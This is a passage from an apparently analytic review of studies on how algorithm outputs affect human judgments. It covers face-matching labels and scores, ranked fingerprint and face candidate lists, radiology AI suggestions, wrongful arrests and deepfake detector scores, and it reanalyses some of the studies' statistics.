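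In the second experiment, making different-person pairs rare had no reliable effect on overall accuracy, but it made participants readier to answer "same". Overall accuracy is a weak measure here because, when only 5% of pairs show different people, someone who always answers "same" is right 95% of the time but lets every impostor through. The blocks with 10% and 5% different-person pairs each contained only one such pair that was wrongly labelled "same". They therefore provide almost no evidence about how often people accept an impostor when the algorithm is wrong, which is the error that matters most at a border.

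### Scores instead of labels

A label doesn't show how close the algorithm was to giving the other answer. A reviewer who sees the similarity score could rely on the algorithm when the score is far from the threshold and look more carefully when it is close. Whether people do this seems to depend on how the score is displayed.

Mueller and colleagues showed participants 160 pairs of faces chosen to reflect London's ethnic mix, 16 of which showed different people. Participants knew that about 10% of pairs would be mismatches and that the algorithm had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier tests. They rated each pair on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", first without the algorithm's output and then with it. One group of 54 saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

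The two groups had almost the same sensitivity (d′), and the algorithm's output improved it by about the same amount in both. Participants who saw scores changed their ratings a lot when the score was far from the threshold and much less when it was close, and the correlation between the score and the change in rating was 0.68 for same-person pairs. For participants who saw labels, the correlation was close to zero, since they moved towards the algorithm's answer by about the same amount whether its score was close to the threshold or far from it.

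The group with labels was also more inclined to answer "same", which Mueller and colleagues attribute to a long run of "match" labels. But in their third experiment, another 111 participants rated the same pairs without being told about an algorithm, and their tendency to answer "same" did not differ reliably from the label group's in its unaided answers. The score group's tendency was weaker. Scores may therefore have reduced a bias that comes from seeing mostly same-person pairs, and labels may have added little to it.

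Mueller and colleagues recommend always showing users the similarity score. However, their algorithm made no errors on these pairs, so the experiment could measure only underreliance. Underreliance was common, and no participant reached the 100% accuracy that copying the algorithm would have achieved. Smaller changes near the threshold should help if a system's errors cluster there, but this experiment could not test that.

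Three experiments with wrong answers are less encouraging:

- Carragher and Hancock added scores to the labels and gave the two errors scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold than any other pair. Aided performance did not reliably differ from the label-only experiment. With just two errors among 84 pairs, though, better error detection could have raised overall accuracy by at most 2.4 points.
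- Kokje and colleagues found that similarity ratings raised overall accuracy by 1.13 points, all of it on pairs with correct advice. Participants also became more certain of their answers. The ratings for wrong advice clustered near the threshold, so a warning was available, but participants caught no more errors.
- Ng (2024), in *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, showed dissimilarity scores alongside wrong labels and found no effect on decisions and no improvement in how well people matched their trust to the system's reliability.

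All three showed the score together with a label, while Mueller and colleagues showed it alone. Participants who see only a score of 0.55 have to decide what a marginal result means, but if the word "same" appears next to it, they can take the score as support for an answer the system has already given. Kokje and colleagues propose a similar explanation, which fits the results, but the experiments also differed in their faces, participants and system accuracy. Nobody has yet shown that a score alone helps people catch real errors, which would be the strongest reason to replace labels with scores.

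### Trust, skill and training

If underreliance accounts for much of the shortfall, people who trust the algorithm more should do better. The study by Carragher and colleagues that Kokje and colleagues cite found that they do, but that greater trust also has a drawback. Its 160 participants judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with labels from a system that was 95% accurate. Average accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the labels. Participants who trusted the system more than their own ability tended to achieve more of the improvement available to them (correlation of 0.32).

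The system was wrong on two of the 40 aided pairs. Without labels, participants had judged an average of about 1.55 of two such pairs correctly, whether they trusted the system or not. With wrong labels, the average fell to 1.33 among the 30 who said they did not trust it and to 1.06 among the 130 who did. This comparison was exploratory and one group was small, but it fits the idea that trust makes people less likely to overrule a system's correct answers and more likely to accept its errors.

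Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how someone uses advice. Thirty-seven participants scored exactly 95%, the same as the system. Eight of them accepted all of its answers, while another eight corrected both of its errors but rejected two correct answers. An agency looking only at accuracy would treat the two groups as equivalent, although the first contributed nothing as reviewers.

Fifteen of the 160 participants scored 100% by catching both of the system's errors and accepting all 38 of its correct answers. If every participant had had the average chance of making each mistake, only about three would have scored 100%, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Participants who equalled or beat the system were already better at matching faces without help, averaging 85.7% compared with 79.2% for the rest. It is unclear whether they could repeat the result over a working week with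 harder photographs.

Mueller and colleagues found no relation between trust and accuracy with AI help. They measured attitudes to the use of AI in general, whereas Carragher and colleagues compared people's trust in the particular system they were using with their confidence in their own ability. That comparison seems more relevant to someone deciding whether to overrule a label. In both studies, people who were good at matching faces alone also tended to do well with help.

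Professional skill offers limited protection against an algorithm's errors. Ng compared 28 professionals, including 17 facial examiners, with 28 untrained people matched by sex and approximate age. Participants judged each pair of faces, saw the system's label and could then change their answer. Half of the labels were wrong, and participants did not know how reliable the system was. With correct labels, professionals were right on 95.4% of pairs and untrained people on 87.5%. With wrong labels, the figures fell to 71.8% and 68.2%, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically reliable.

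The professionals trusted the labels less, and both groups rated wrong labels as less trustworthy than correct ones. They apparently had some sense of which labels were doubtful, yet their accuracy was still much lower when the label was wrong. Because the sample was small and included a mixture of occupations, it is hard to say how facial examiners in particular would do, and an examiner preparing evidence would have far more time. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that experts' greater skill lets them ignore a label.

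### What the reviewer is there to do

The average person who would otherwise match faces alone, such as a shop assistant checking a customer's age, makes fewer mistakes with advice from an accurate algorithm. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, accurate labels removed between about a quarter and two-fifths of the errors participants had made without help. People sometimes accept a wrong label, but the labels prevent more errors than they cause.

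When the algorithm mislabels a pair of faces, people who have seen the label do worse than people who have not. Labels can therefore raise average accuracy while making reviewers worse at catching the algorithm's mistakes, even though they are employed to catch them. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found both effects in the same participants, whose accuracy improved overall with the labels but fell when the system was wrong.

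I find the second reading more relevant to agencies that already trust an algorithm with most decisions, since their alternative to human review is the algorithm alone. The experiments don't prove that human review is useless there, because the participants had little at stake and the algorithm's apparent superiority partly reflects the number of errors the researchers chose to give it. People and algorithms also use different information, and Carragher and Hancock cite research in which averaging their separate judgments outperformed both. Showing the advice only after a first answer or on request may preserve more of what the person knows, and *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compares these arrangements with showing it from the start.

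The balance between the two mistakes also depends on which of the algorithm's answers a person sees. Carragher and Hancock report that the European border agency allows automated gates to reject up to 5% of genuine travellers but requires them to accept fewer than 0.1% of impostors. Suppose 10,000 travellers include ten impostors. A gate at those limits would reject about 500 genuine travellers and almost certainly all ten impostors. An officer handling the rejections would see only "different" answers, and about 98% of them would be wrong, even though the gate is right about 95% of the time overall. The officer would be correct to overrule nearly all of them, but the danger would be overruling the gate on the ten impostors too. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, "same" and "different" labels were equally reliable, so the rates of overreliance and underreliance they found cannot be assumed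 to apply to that officer.

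## Ranked candidate lists, match scores and the effect of training

Unlike an automated gate, which compares a traveller with one passport photograph, a police search compares one image with everything in a database and returns a candidate list, usually ordered by match score. The examiner sees which faces or fingerprints the algorithm selected, their order and often their scores. Fingerprint examiners worked with such lists long before face recognition became common, so some of the best evidence on how a list affects experts comes from their field.

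### Why a search returns lookalikes

A fingerprint search usually starts from a latent print, a mark that a finger has left on a surface. AAAS (2017), a report by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, explains that search systems quickly find the stored prints most similar to the latent one but are not designed to decide whether two prints come from the same finger.

Suppose one stranger in a million resembles the person in a security image closely enough to deceive a careful examiner. The chance that a database of N strangers contains at least one such lookalike is:

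1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

The chance that the database contains a lookalike is about 1% for 10,000 people, 63% for a million and more than 99.99% for ten million. If the lookalike is in the database, the search will probably put them near the top of the list. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* notes that a larger database is also more likely to contain the true source. Expanding the database therefore finds more of the right people but makes the examiner's comparisons harder.

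In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) measured how hard such comparisons are with real Australian passport photographs. For each photograph, commercial software picked the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photograph of the person being searched for. Students had to find that person or say that the person was absent. They were right on 45.1% of lists when the person was an adult and 39.0% when the person was a child.

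In an older experiment that White and colleagues cite, people made errors on only about 30% of arrays of ten faces. Those photographs were taken minutes apart, while the adult passport photographs were taken almost ten years apart on average. But ageing can make a face harder to find only if the person is in the list, and the students also did badly on lists without the person. White and colleagues conclude that software searching a huge database had found strangers who were easier to mistake for the target than those earlier researchers had picked by hand. This conclusion is based on comparing separate studies, but it is what we would expect from the arithmetic above.

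Fingerprint examiners seem to handle lookalikes much better. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 practising examiners judged pairs of prints that came from searches of the FBI's current database. They wrongly identified 0.2% of the non-matching pairs as matches, and one participant made most of those errors. The study found no evidence that this error rate was higher than in an earlier test, which used a system that returned less similar non-matches. Examiners wrongly excluded 4.2% of the matching pairs. However, they judged one pair at a time, so the results don't show how they respond to a ranked list.

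### What the top rank is worth

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, note that when a fingerprint search finds the right person, that person is usually first in the list, so the rank is useful information. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, warn that if 95% of successful searches put the right print first, examiners may pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them.

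How strongly a top rank indicates a match also depends on how often the list contains the person sought. The table below is based on Gibb and Riemen's 95% and the assumption that an examiner never wrongly rejects the first candidate. The last row uses an estimate, cited by White and colleagues, that one in 400 passport applications is fraudulent, and the assumption that the list for every fraudulent application contains a match.

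| Lists that contain the right person | First candidate is the right person | A lower candidate is, once the examiner has rejected the first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 0.6% |
| 0.25% | 0.24% | 0.01% |

When half of the lists contain the right person, it makes sense to start with the first-ranked face, although an examiner who stopped there would miss one match in twenty. In the passport office, more than 99% of first-ranked faces belong to people who only resemble an innocent applicant. The lists can look the same in both cases because a rank shows who in that database is most similar, but not how similar they are.

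A strong resemblance is also weaker evidence when a search has produced it. If detectives already suspect someone because of a witness or a bank record, a strong resemblance to the person in the image is further evidence of guilt, because an innocent suspect would be unlikely to look so similar. A search through ten million faces would find someone with a strong resemblance even if the person in the image were not among them. An examiner impressed by the resemblance may be counting it as new evidence when the algorithm had already selected the face for it.

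### Moving the matching fingerprint

Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested whether a candidate's rank affects experts by giving 23 working fingerprint examiners candidate lists as part of their normal casework (*Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*). Each examiner received 160 lists of 15 prints, for a total of 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons. Some lists contained the matching print, which the researchers placed first, slightly below first, close to the end, or last.

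The position of the matching print affected how often examiners missed it, either by wrongly excluding it or by calling the comparison inconclusive. False identifications were more likely at the top of the list. They occurred even when the matching print was further down, so an examiner could incriminate one person and overlook another in the same search. Stewart and Kukucka, in a later account of the experiment, add that examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top.

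Dror and Wertheim report that position in the list mattered especially when examiners spent less time on a comparison, and that the match scores of the matching prints had no effect. Examiners were therefore responding more to the order of the list, or to habits they had learned from it, than to the scores. They could have learned such habits from years of casework in which most hits came first.

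The result for missed matches is easier to interpret than the result for false identifications, because the researchers moved the matching print, so its position did not depend on how similar it was to the latent print. In an ordinary list, a wrong print is usually at the top because it looks like the latent print, and that resemblance alone could attract more errors. Stewart and Kukucka say the researchers randomised the order of the results. If they randomised the position of every print, rank itself caused the extra false identifications. If they randomised only the position of the matching print, resemblance may have contributed.

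Lower attention is a plausible cause of the misses. Busey, Heise and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing missed identifications and errors in latent fingerprint comparisons using eye-tracking data*, recorded where 121 examiners looked during 1,444 difficult comparisons. Examiners who missed an identification that their colleagues agreed on had typically spent less time on the comparison and looked at fewer regions of the prints. This is a correlation, and some examiners may have stopped early because they thought they had already seen a difference. But it is consistent with people missing matches because they look only briefly at low-ranked prints.

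A candidate's rank cannot explain a missed match if the search never returned that candidate. CSAFE (2025), a forensic science research centre at Iowa State University, summarises a test in which examiners concluded that 41% of the test prints had no match, although the source of each was in the database. They made only two of these errors when the search had returned the right candidate, and they made no false identifications. Almost all of the missed matches must therefore have come from searches that returned only other people's prints. For an agency with results like these, improving the search would recover many more matches than improving how the list is displayed.

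### Random scores beside faces

The fingerprint examiners ignored match scores, but people who compare faces may not. For *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) recruited 149 American adults online to act as facial examiners. Participants saw a security-camera image of a robber and three candidates whom face recognition software had supposedly found. They rated from 1 to 7 how similar each candidate looked to the robber, then chose one as the robber or answered "none of them".

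In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, they randomly assigned each candidate a biographical detail. One man had convictions for similar crimes, one had served in the Coast Guard, and one had been in prison during the robbery.

| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
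| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar crimes in the past | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |

Participants gave higher similarity ratings to candidates with higher match scores, but the 110 who chose someone were about equally likely to choose each candidate. With so few choices, each candidate's share of them has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest preference for the candidate with the highest score.

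Even so, participants' choices did not match their ratings well. If they had always chosen the face they rated highest, the candidate with a score of 98 should have received about 48% of the choices, assuming that the three ratings were independent and roughly normally distributed. It received 34.5%. One possible explanation is that the scores changed the ratings without making the faces look more alike. Participants who had just read that an algorithm measured a similarity of 98 may have partly repeated the algorithm's answer when rating similarity, but relied on the faces themselves when asked who committed the robbery.

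If so, a score could influence an examiner's statement that two faces are "very similar" more than it influences the examiner's final conclusion. That would matter in forensic reports, which often describe how similar the faces are as well as giving an opinion on identity.

The scores may not fully explain the ratings either. The first face on the page always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the scores from the effect of position on the page.

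Biography had the opposite pattern. It barely changed the ratings, and the overall difference fell just short of statistical significance, but the man with a criminal record received half of the choices. By the same rough calculation, his ratings would predict only about 39%. This is an example of contextual bias, in which information outside the item examined changes a conclusion. Some face recognition systems show such details next to the scores, so both can influence an examiner at the same time.

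The biography task used only Black faces and the score task only white faces, while 69% of the participants were white. People find faces of another race harder to match, and outside information has more influence on difficult judgments. Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of race from that of the kind of information, so the results don't establish that a criminal record sways people's decisions while a score doesn't.

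In a pilot test, the average similarity ratings of the three white candidates also varied more (2.95 to 3.73) than those of the three Black candidates (2.69 to 3.07). Participants in the score task may therefore have had one candidate who looked like the best choice whatever his score, while those in the biography task had three who were nearly tied.

About a quarter of the choices in the biography task went to the man who had been in prison during the robbery. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "prison" but not the dates. Attention was certainly a problem, since only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors when later asked which of six statements about the candidates were true.

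None of the candidates was the robber, so the 74% of participants who chose someone in the score task were all wrong. The experiment shows that uninformative scores can change how similar people say faces are, but with the robber absent, it cannot show whether high scores help people find the right person when that person is in the list, as real scores often would. Gibb and Riemen report that Dutch police were considering hiding scores and shuffling candidate lists because of this sort of bias.

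### Accuracy and resistance to influence

Fingerprint examiners were affected by rank despite their expertise, whereas Stewart and Kukucka tested members of the public. Whether training protects people who compare faces depends partly on how accurate they are alone and partly on how much an algorithm's output sways them. An examiner who is accurate alone could still be easily swayed by the output.

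In White and colleagues' second experiment, 24 facial reviewers and seven facial examiners from the Australian passport office judged the same kind of eight-face lists as the students, with 18 seconds for each. The reviewers used the software every day, checking an average of 60 lists. They were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for 48 untrained participants. The facial examiners, who had more training and did more detailed comparisons, were right 69.1% of the time.

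Practice does not explain the examiners' advantage, because accuracy had no relation to years of service in either professional group. Among passport staff, individual accuracy ranged from 20% to 85%. Training may have helped the examiners, but they also received feedback and discussed cases with one another, and talented people may have been more likely to stay in the job. The group of examiners was also small. Stewart and Kukucka cite later work in which professional examiners again had an average error rate of around 30% on simulated searches, with wide differences between individuals.

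Examiners missed the right person about as often as everyone else but were much less likely to choose a wrong face. Because candidate lists encourage people to choose someone, this skill should prevent some false identifications even if examiners are as easily influenced as anyone.

White and colleagues put the faces in random positions, so participants had no ranking to follow. Their experiment measured only accuracy, not resistance, which is how little a person's answers to the same items change when misleading output appears. Suppose an examiner judges 90% of a set of pairs correctly without help and 75% after seeing wrong scores, while an untrained participant falls from 65% to 60%. The examiner is more accurate in both conditions but less resistant, with a drop of 15 percentage points compared with 5.

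Signal detection theory suggests some connection between the two. As with masked and unmasked faces, output of a fixed weight shifts the criterion in inverse proportion to sensitivity (d′). Output that shifts the criterion by 0.4 for a participant with a d′ of 1 should shift it by 0.2 for an examiner with a d′ of 2. But this protection should shrink on the closest lookalikes, because examiners, too, are less sensitive there.

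Ng's experiment suggests that this protection is limited, because the professionals' lead over untrained people was only about half as large with wrong labels as with correct ones. Stewart and Kukucka also cite a study in which misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators and students equally. In another, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

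Misleading context can influence experts without causing them to make more errors. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, gave fingerprint specialists and novices misleading context while they checked comparisons. The context led novices to wrong answers, but the specialists became more cautious and gave fewer definite conclusions. Withholding a conclusion is safer than making a false identification, though it can still deprive a court of a correct one.

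### Evidence from radiology

Radiologists also look for subtle signs in images while software suggests an answer, and researchers have compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

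| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that tested its staff only on those cases would have seen little benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

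This comparison doesn't show how each group would have rated the same mammograms without the suggestions. The most experienced radiologists may therefore have been harder to influence, or equally influenced but better at reading mammograms. The suggestions were also wrong much more often than those of a system fit for clinical use should be.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment that separates the two better. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm where there was none. Without the AI, inexperienced and very experienced readers both gave these scans the lowest suspicion rating, "unremarkable", 63.3% of the time. With the AI, this rate fell to 23.3% for inexperienced readers and did not change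 for very experienced ones. For moderately experienced readers, it fell from 60.0% to 46.7%.

So readers who did equally well on these scans without help differed greatly in how much a wrong answer swayed them. This is the clearest sign in these studies that experience can make people more resistant to wrong answers as well as more accurate. But each group contributed only 30 such ratings from a handful of readers, and the mammography experiment found large effects even among specialists. Experienced radiologists also have years of medical training and often see later test results that show whether a reading was right. A passport officer who overlooks a fraudulent application may never find out, which could be one reason length of service did not improve accuracy in the Australian passport office.

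None of these comparisons randomly assigned people to training, so they don't show how a course would affect existing staff. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US government audit which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Untrained staff at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches in total.

Warning people about bias is unlikely to be enough to prevent it. AAAS points to psychological research showing that people have little insight into what has influenced their judgments. To correct for a score, examiners would have to know how much it had affected them and in which direction. An examiner who honestly testifies that the score made no difference may be mistaken. It is not yet known whether face comparison training reduces the influence of ranks and scores, and Stewart and Kukucka call for research on this.

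### What wrongful arrests can show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false face recognition matches by March 2026. In one of the most recent, police arrested a Tennessee grandmother for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home because she could not pay her bills.

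Such cases prove that a false match can get past every person who is supposed to stop it and that the damage can be severe, but not how often this happens. New York police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in the first five years of its use. Dividing the known wrongful arrests by a total like this would not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many others remain undiscovered.

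An arrest also does not show why the reviewer accepted the match. The reviewer may have followed a high score, or may have found the faces alike and would have chosen the same person from an unranked list. Finding out which would require other people to judge the same images without the algorithm's output. Robert Williams was ninth on the candidate list in his case, so a simple preference for the top rank cannot explain why the reviewer chose him, although the search had still selected him from a whole database.

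Poor search images and a lack of corroborating evidence also contribute to wrongful arrests. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit. The search image was a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face, and no reviewer could have made a reliable identification from it, whatever the software showed. Police then arrested Gatlin without corroborating evidence.

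An older fingerprint case is more informative because an official inquiry reconstructed the examiners' reasoning. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, FBI examiners wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as the source of a print on a bag of detonators. According to the inquiry, as quoted by AAAS, they first found as many as ten points of unusual similarity, then began to see further features in the latent print that were not there but that Mayfield's prints had suggested. The candidate's prints changed what the examiners saw and recorded as well as their conclusion.

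Even this inquiry could not determine how much of the error came from the search. AAAS reports that Mayfield's being a Muslim also improperly influenced the examiners. But an independent examiner whom Mayfield had hired made the same identification, which suggests that the fingerprints were similar enough to mislead an expert with good reason to look for differences.

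## How deepfake detector outputs change judgments of authenticity

People who judge whether a video is authentic often have no genuine version to compare it with, so a detector score may be the only check on their own judgment. In face matching, an examiner who doubts a match score can compare the two photographs again.

*Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the first large test of how a deepfake detector's scores affect people's judgments. On a public website, participants watched videos one at a time and moved a slider to show how confident they were that each was a deepfake. They then saw the detector's score for that video and could move the slider again. More than 9,000 people found the site on their own, and the researchers recruited another 304, most of whom judged 20 videos. The videos were 50 ten-second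 clips of unknown actors saying uncontroversial things, 25 fake and 25 real, plus four videos of political leaders. Participants knew that half of the videos were fake.

| Videos | Correct before the score | Correct after the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 clips of actors | 66% | 73% | +7 points |
| 40 clips where the detector was right | – | – | +10.4 points |
| 10 clips where it was wrong or undecided | – | – | −2.7 points |
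| Kim Jong-un deepfake, score of 2% | 56% | 34% | −22 points |
| Vladimir Putin deepfake, score of 8% | 70% | 55% | −15 points |

The figures for the 50 clips are for the recruited participants. All the figures come from the 2021 manuscript. The abstract of the journal version, *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), gives the same number of participants and general findings, but not these percentages.

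The average loss of 2.7 points may understate the harm wrong scores can do, because the detector was undecided on most of those ten clips. It classed 22 of the 50 clips as real and 21 as fake, and gave the other seven a score of about 50%. Since it was right on 19 real clips and 21 fakes, it must have been clearly wrong on only three clips, all fakes. Answers got worse on eight of the ten clips, so some undecided scores also did harm, perhaps by making people doubt a correct answer. The largest loss was 18 points, on a blurry fake with a score of 28%.

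Confident errors misled people more. After seeing a score of 2%, at least two in five of the people who had recognised the Kim deepfake changed their minds. They had more clues than in the videos of actors, since they could consider whether Kim would speak English or say such a thing. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only two such videos.

Everyone saw the detector's score before revising, so part of the overall gain in accuracy could have come from having a second chance to answer. But a second chance cannot easily explain why accuracy rose when the detector was right and fell when it was wrong. The recruited participants also spent a median of only three seconds revising.

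As in face matching, people improved with the detector's help but still did worse than the detector alone. With help, participants were right on 73% of the clips, compared with 80% for the detector, and they changed their confidence in only 24% of trials. The abstract's statement that people with the detector's help outperformed both unaided people and the detector alone applies to the average of many participants' answers, not to a typical individual.

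The detector won a contest that ended in 2020 and is long outdated. A current one might help much more on these clips, so the seven-point gain is weak evidence about today's tools. The losses after confident errors are more likely to persist with current detectors, because they still make such errors. Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, tested three free AI classifiers, and all three missed all ten images made with HeyGen, a commercial avatar generator. The classifiers' confidence could be high even when they missed a fake. Pasternak and colleagues note that post-processing and deliberate evasion also make detectors less accurate.

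### Labels that are right half the time

The detector in the 2021 experiment was usually right, so moving towards its score usually made a judgment more accurate. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* by showing participants predictions, half of which were wrong. The 295 online participants, who did not know this, judged 80 faces, half of them real and half synthetic. A card beside each face predicted whether it was real or synthetic. Some participants read that the predictions came from AI and others that they came from humans. Each face had a correct prediction for some participants and a wrong one for others, so differences between the faces cannot explain the results.

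Participants judged 75.8% of faces correctly when the labels were correct and 56.8% when the labels were wrong. Their overall accuracy was 66%.

Participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct labels but only 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues infer that participants used the labels strategically, relying on them when they were useful. But someone who ignored every label would also agree more often with the correct ones, because people judge most of these faces correctly. With 71% accuracy, that person would agree with 0.71 × 40 = 28.4 correct labels and 0.29 × 40 = 11.6 wrong ones.

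| | Agreement with correct labels | Agreement with wrong labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if ignoring labels | 28.4 of 40 | 11.6 of 40 | 40 of 80 |
| Observed | 30.3 of 40 | 17.3 of 40 | 47.6 of 80 |
| Difference | +1.9 | +5.7 | +7.6 |

Participants appear to have followed correct and wrong labels about equally readily. They accepted about two more correct labels than expected and nearly six more wrong ones, but these counts exaggerate the difference because correct labels could change fewer answers. Only 11.6 answers would otherwise have been wrong, and correct labels led participants to fix about 16% of them. Wrong labels led them to abandon about 20% of the 28.4 answers that would otherwise have been right.

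That conclusion depends on how accurate people are without labels, which the experiment did not measure. Pearson and colleagues took their faces from an earlier study by Nightingale and Farid, and found no reliable difference between their own participants' 66% accuracy with labels and the 67% unaided accuracy in that study. However, a table in Pearson and colleagues' paper shows unaided accuracy of about 71% on the selected faces, which would mean that the labels lowered accuracy by about five points. If the right figure is 67%, the labels did little overall harm, correcting about 27% of the wrong answers and making 15% of the right ones wrong, which would suggest that people used the labels somewhat strategically.

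Scientific American reported that untrained people averaged 48.2% on the original collection of faces, no better than guessing. Pearson and colleagues selected faces that between 64% and 84% of earlier participants had judged correctly. Luck probably raised some of those percentages, so new participants would be expected to do somewhat worse on the same faces. Their accuracy without labels may therefore lie between 48.2% and the earlier participants' scores, but the study had no group without labels to measure it.

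The total number of agreements avoids this problem. Since half of the labels were correct, people who ignored them should agree with about 40 of the 80, however skilled they are. Participants agreed with 47.6, so the labels influenced them.

Participants' reports at the end of how much they had used the labels were a poor guide to how much the labels had influenced them. Those who said they had read the labels but not used them still agreed with an average of 43.5 of the 80 labels (standard error 0.6). They were right on 74% of faces with correct labels and 65% of faces with wrong ones. Those who said they had always used the labels agreed with an average of only 49.7.

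The criterion needs reinterpreting too. The paper reports a d′ of 0.90 and a c of −0.28, and reads the negative c as a tendency to answer "real". But it defines a hit as a right answer beside a correct label and a false alarm as a wrong answer beside a wrong label. In both cases, the participant has agreed with the label. The average counts give:

d′ = z(0.7575) − z(0.4325) = 0.70 + 0.17 = 0.87

c = −½[z(0.7575) + z(0.4325)] = −½(0.70 − 0.17) = −0.26

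The negative c therefore shows that participants tended to agree with the labels. It doesn't show whether they favoured "real" over "synthetic".

### Who the advice comes from

Participants agreed with 48.4 labels on average when the labels were presented as coming from AI, and 46.9 when they were presented as coming from humans. The difference was not statistically significant, similar to what Howard and colleagues found for face matching. But the margin of error is about two labels, so AI labels could have had up to 50% more influence than human ones.

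Students in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) estimated how much of a news article a human had written, saw another estimate and could then revise their own. They did move further towards ChatGPT's estimates than towards those of other students, and they also relied more on linguistic experts than on students. This suggests that they cared about who was likely to be good at the task, whereas the humans in the face experiment could have been anyone. Their accuracy improved mainly when they relied on good advice.

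Attitudes to AI may also affect these judgments. Pearson and colleagues found that d′ was 0.15 lower for each point by which participants rejected negative statements about AI on a five-point scale. Agreement with positive statements had no reliable relation with d′. The relation with negative statements was reliable among participants who saw AI labels but not among those who saw human labels, and Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI advice may be uniquely able to bias people. The evidence is too weak for that claim, because a reliable result in one group and an unreliable one in another do not prove that the groups differ. People who are comfortable with AI may also be worse at recognising synthetic faces even without a label.

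### Stated error rates, risk and trust

Detector vendors often publish error rates, which should help users decide how much weight to give an output. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, tested whether these rates help. They recruited 400 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 390. Each participant judged 32 faces labelled by one fictitious detector and 32 labelled by another. Participants read that one detector wrongly flagged 3% of real images and the other 30%, but both were actually right exactly half the time.

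To vary how risky deepfakes seemed, the researchers had half of the participants first read two accounts of the harm they can cause. The table shows how often participants answered "synthetic" after each label.

| Reading beforehand and stated false alarm rate | Label "synthetic" | Label "real" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 3% | 59% | 33% | 26 points |
| None, 30% | 53% | 26% | 27 points |
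| Accounts of harm, 3% | 57% | 30% | 27 points |
| Accounts of harm, 30% | 63% | 28% | 35 points |

Each label was right half the time, so people who ignored the labels would have answered "synthetic" equally often after either label. The last column therefore measures the labels' influence. This influence was almost the same in three of the four conditions, although participants believed that one detector produced ten times as many false alarms as the other.

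Participants should have trusted a "synthetic" label much more when it came from the detector with the 3% false alarm rate than from the one with the 30% rate. If both detectors caught 90% of fakes, the label would be 30 times as likely to appear on a fake as on a real item with the first detector, but only 3 times as likely with the second. Instead, participants who had read no accounts of harm answered "synthetic" less often with the 30% detector, whichever label it gave. They may have taken the warning about false alarms as a general reason to answer "real". Zhou and colleagues suggest that participants may have expected a detector with many false alarms to miss few fakes, which would make its "real" labels more trustworthy. That would be a sensible guess, since lowering a detector's threshold produces more false alarms and fewer missed fakes, but participants had no information about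 missed fakes.

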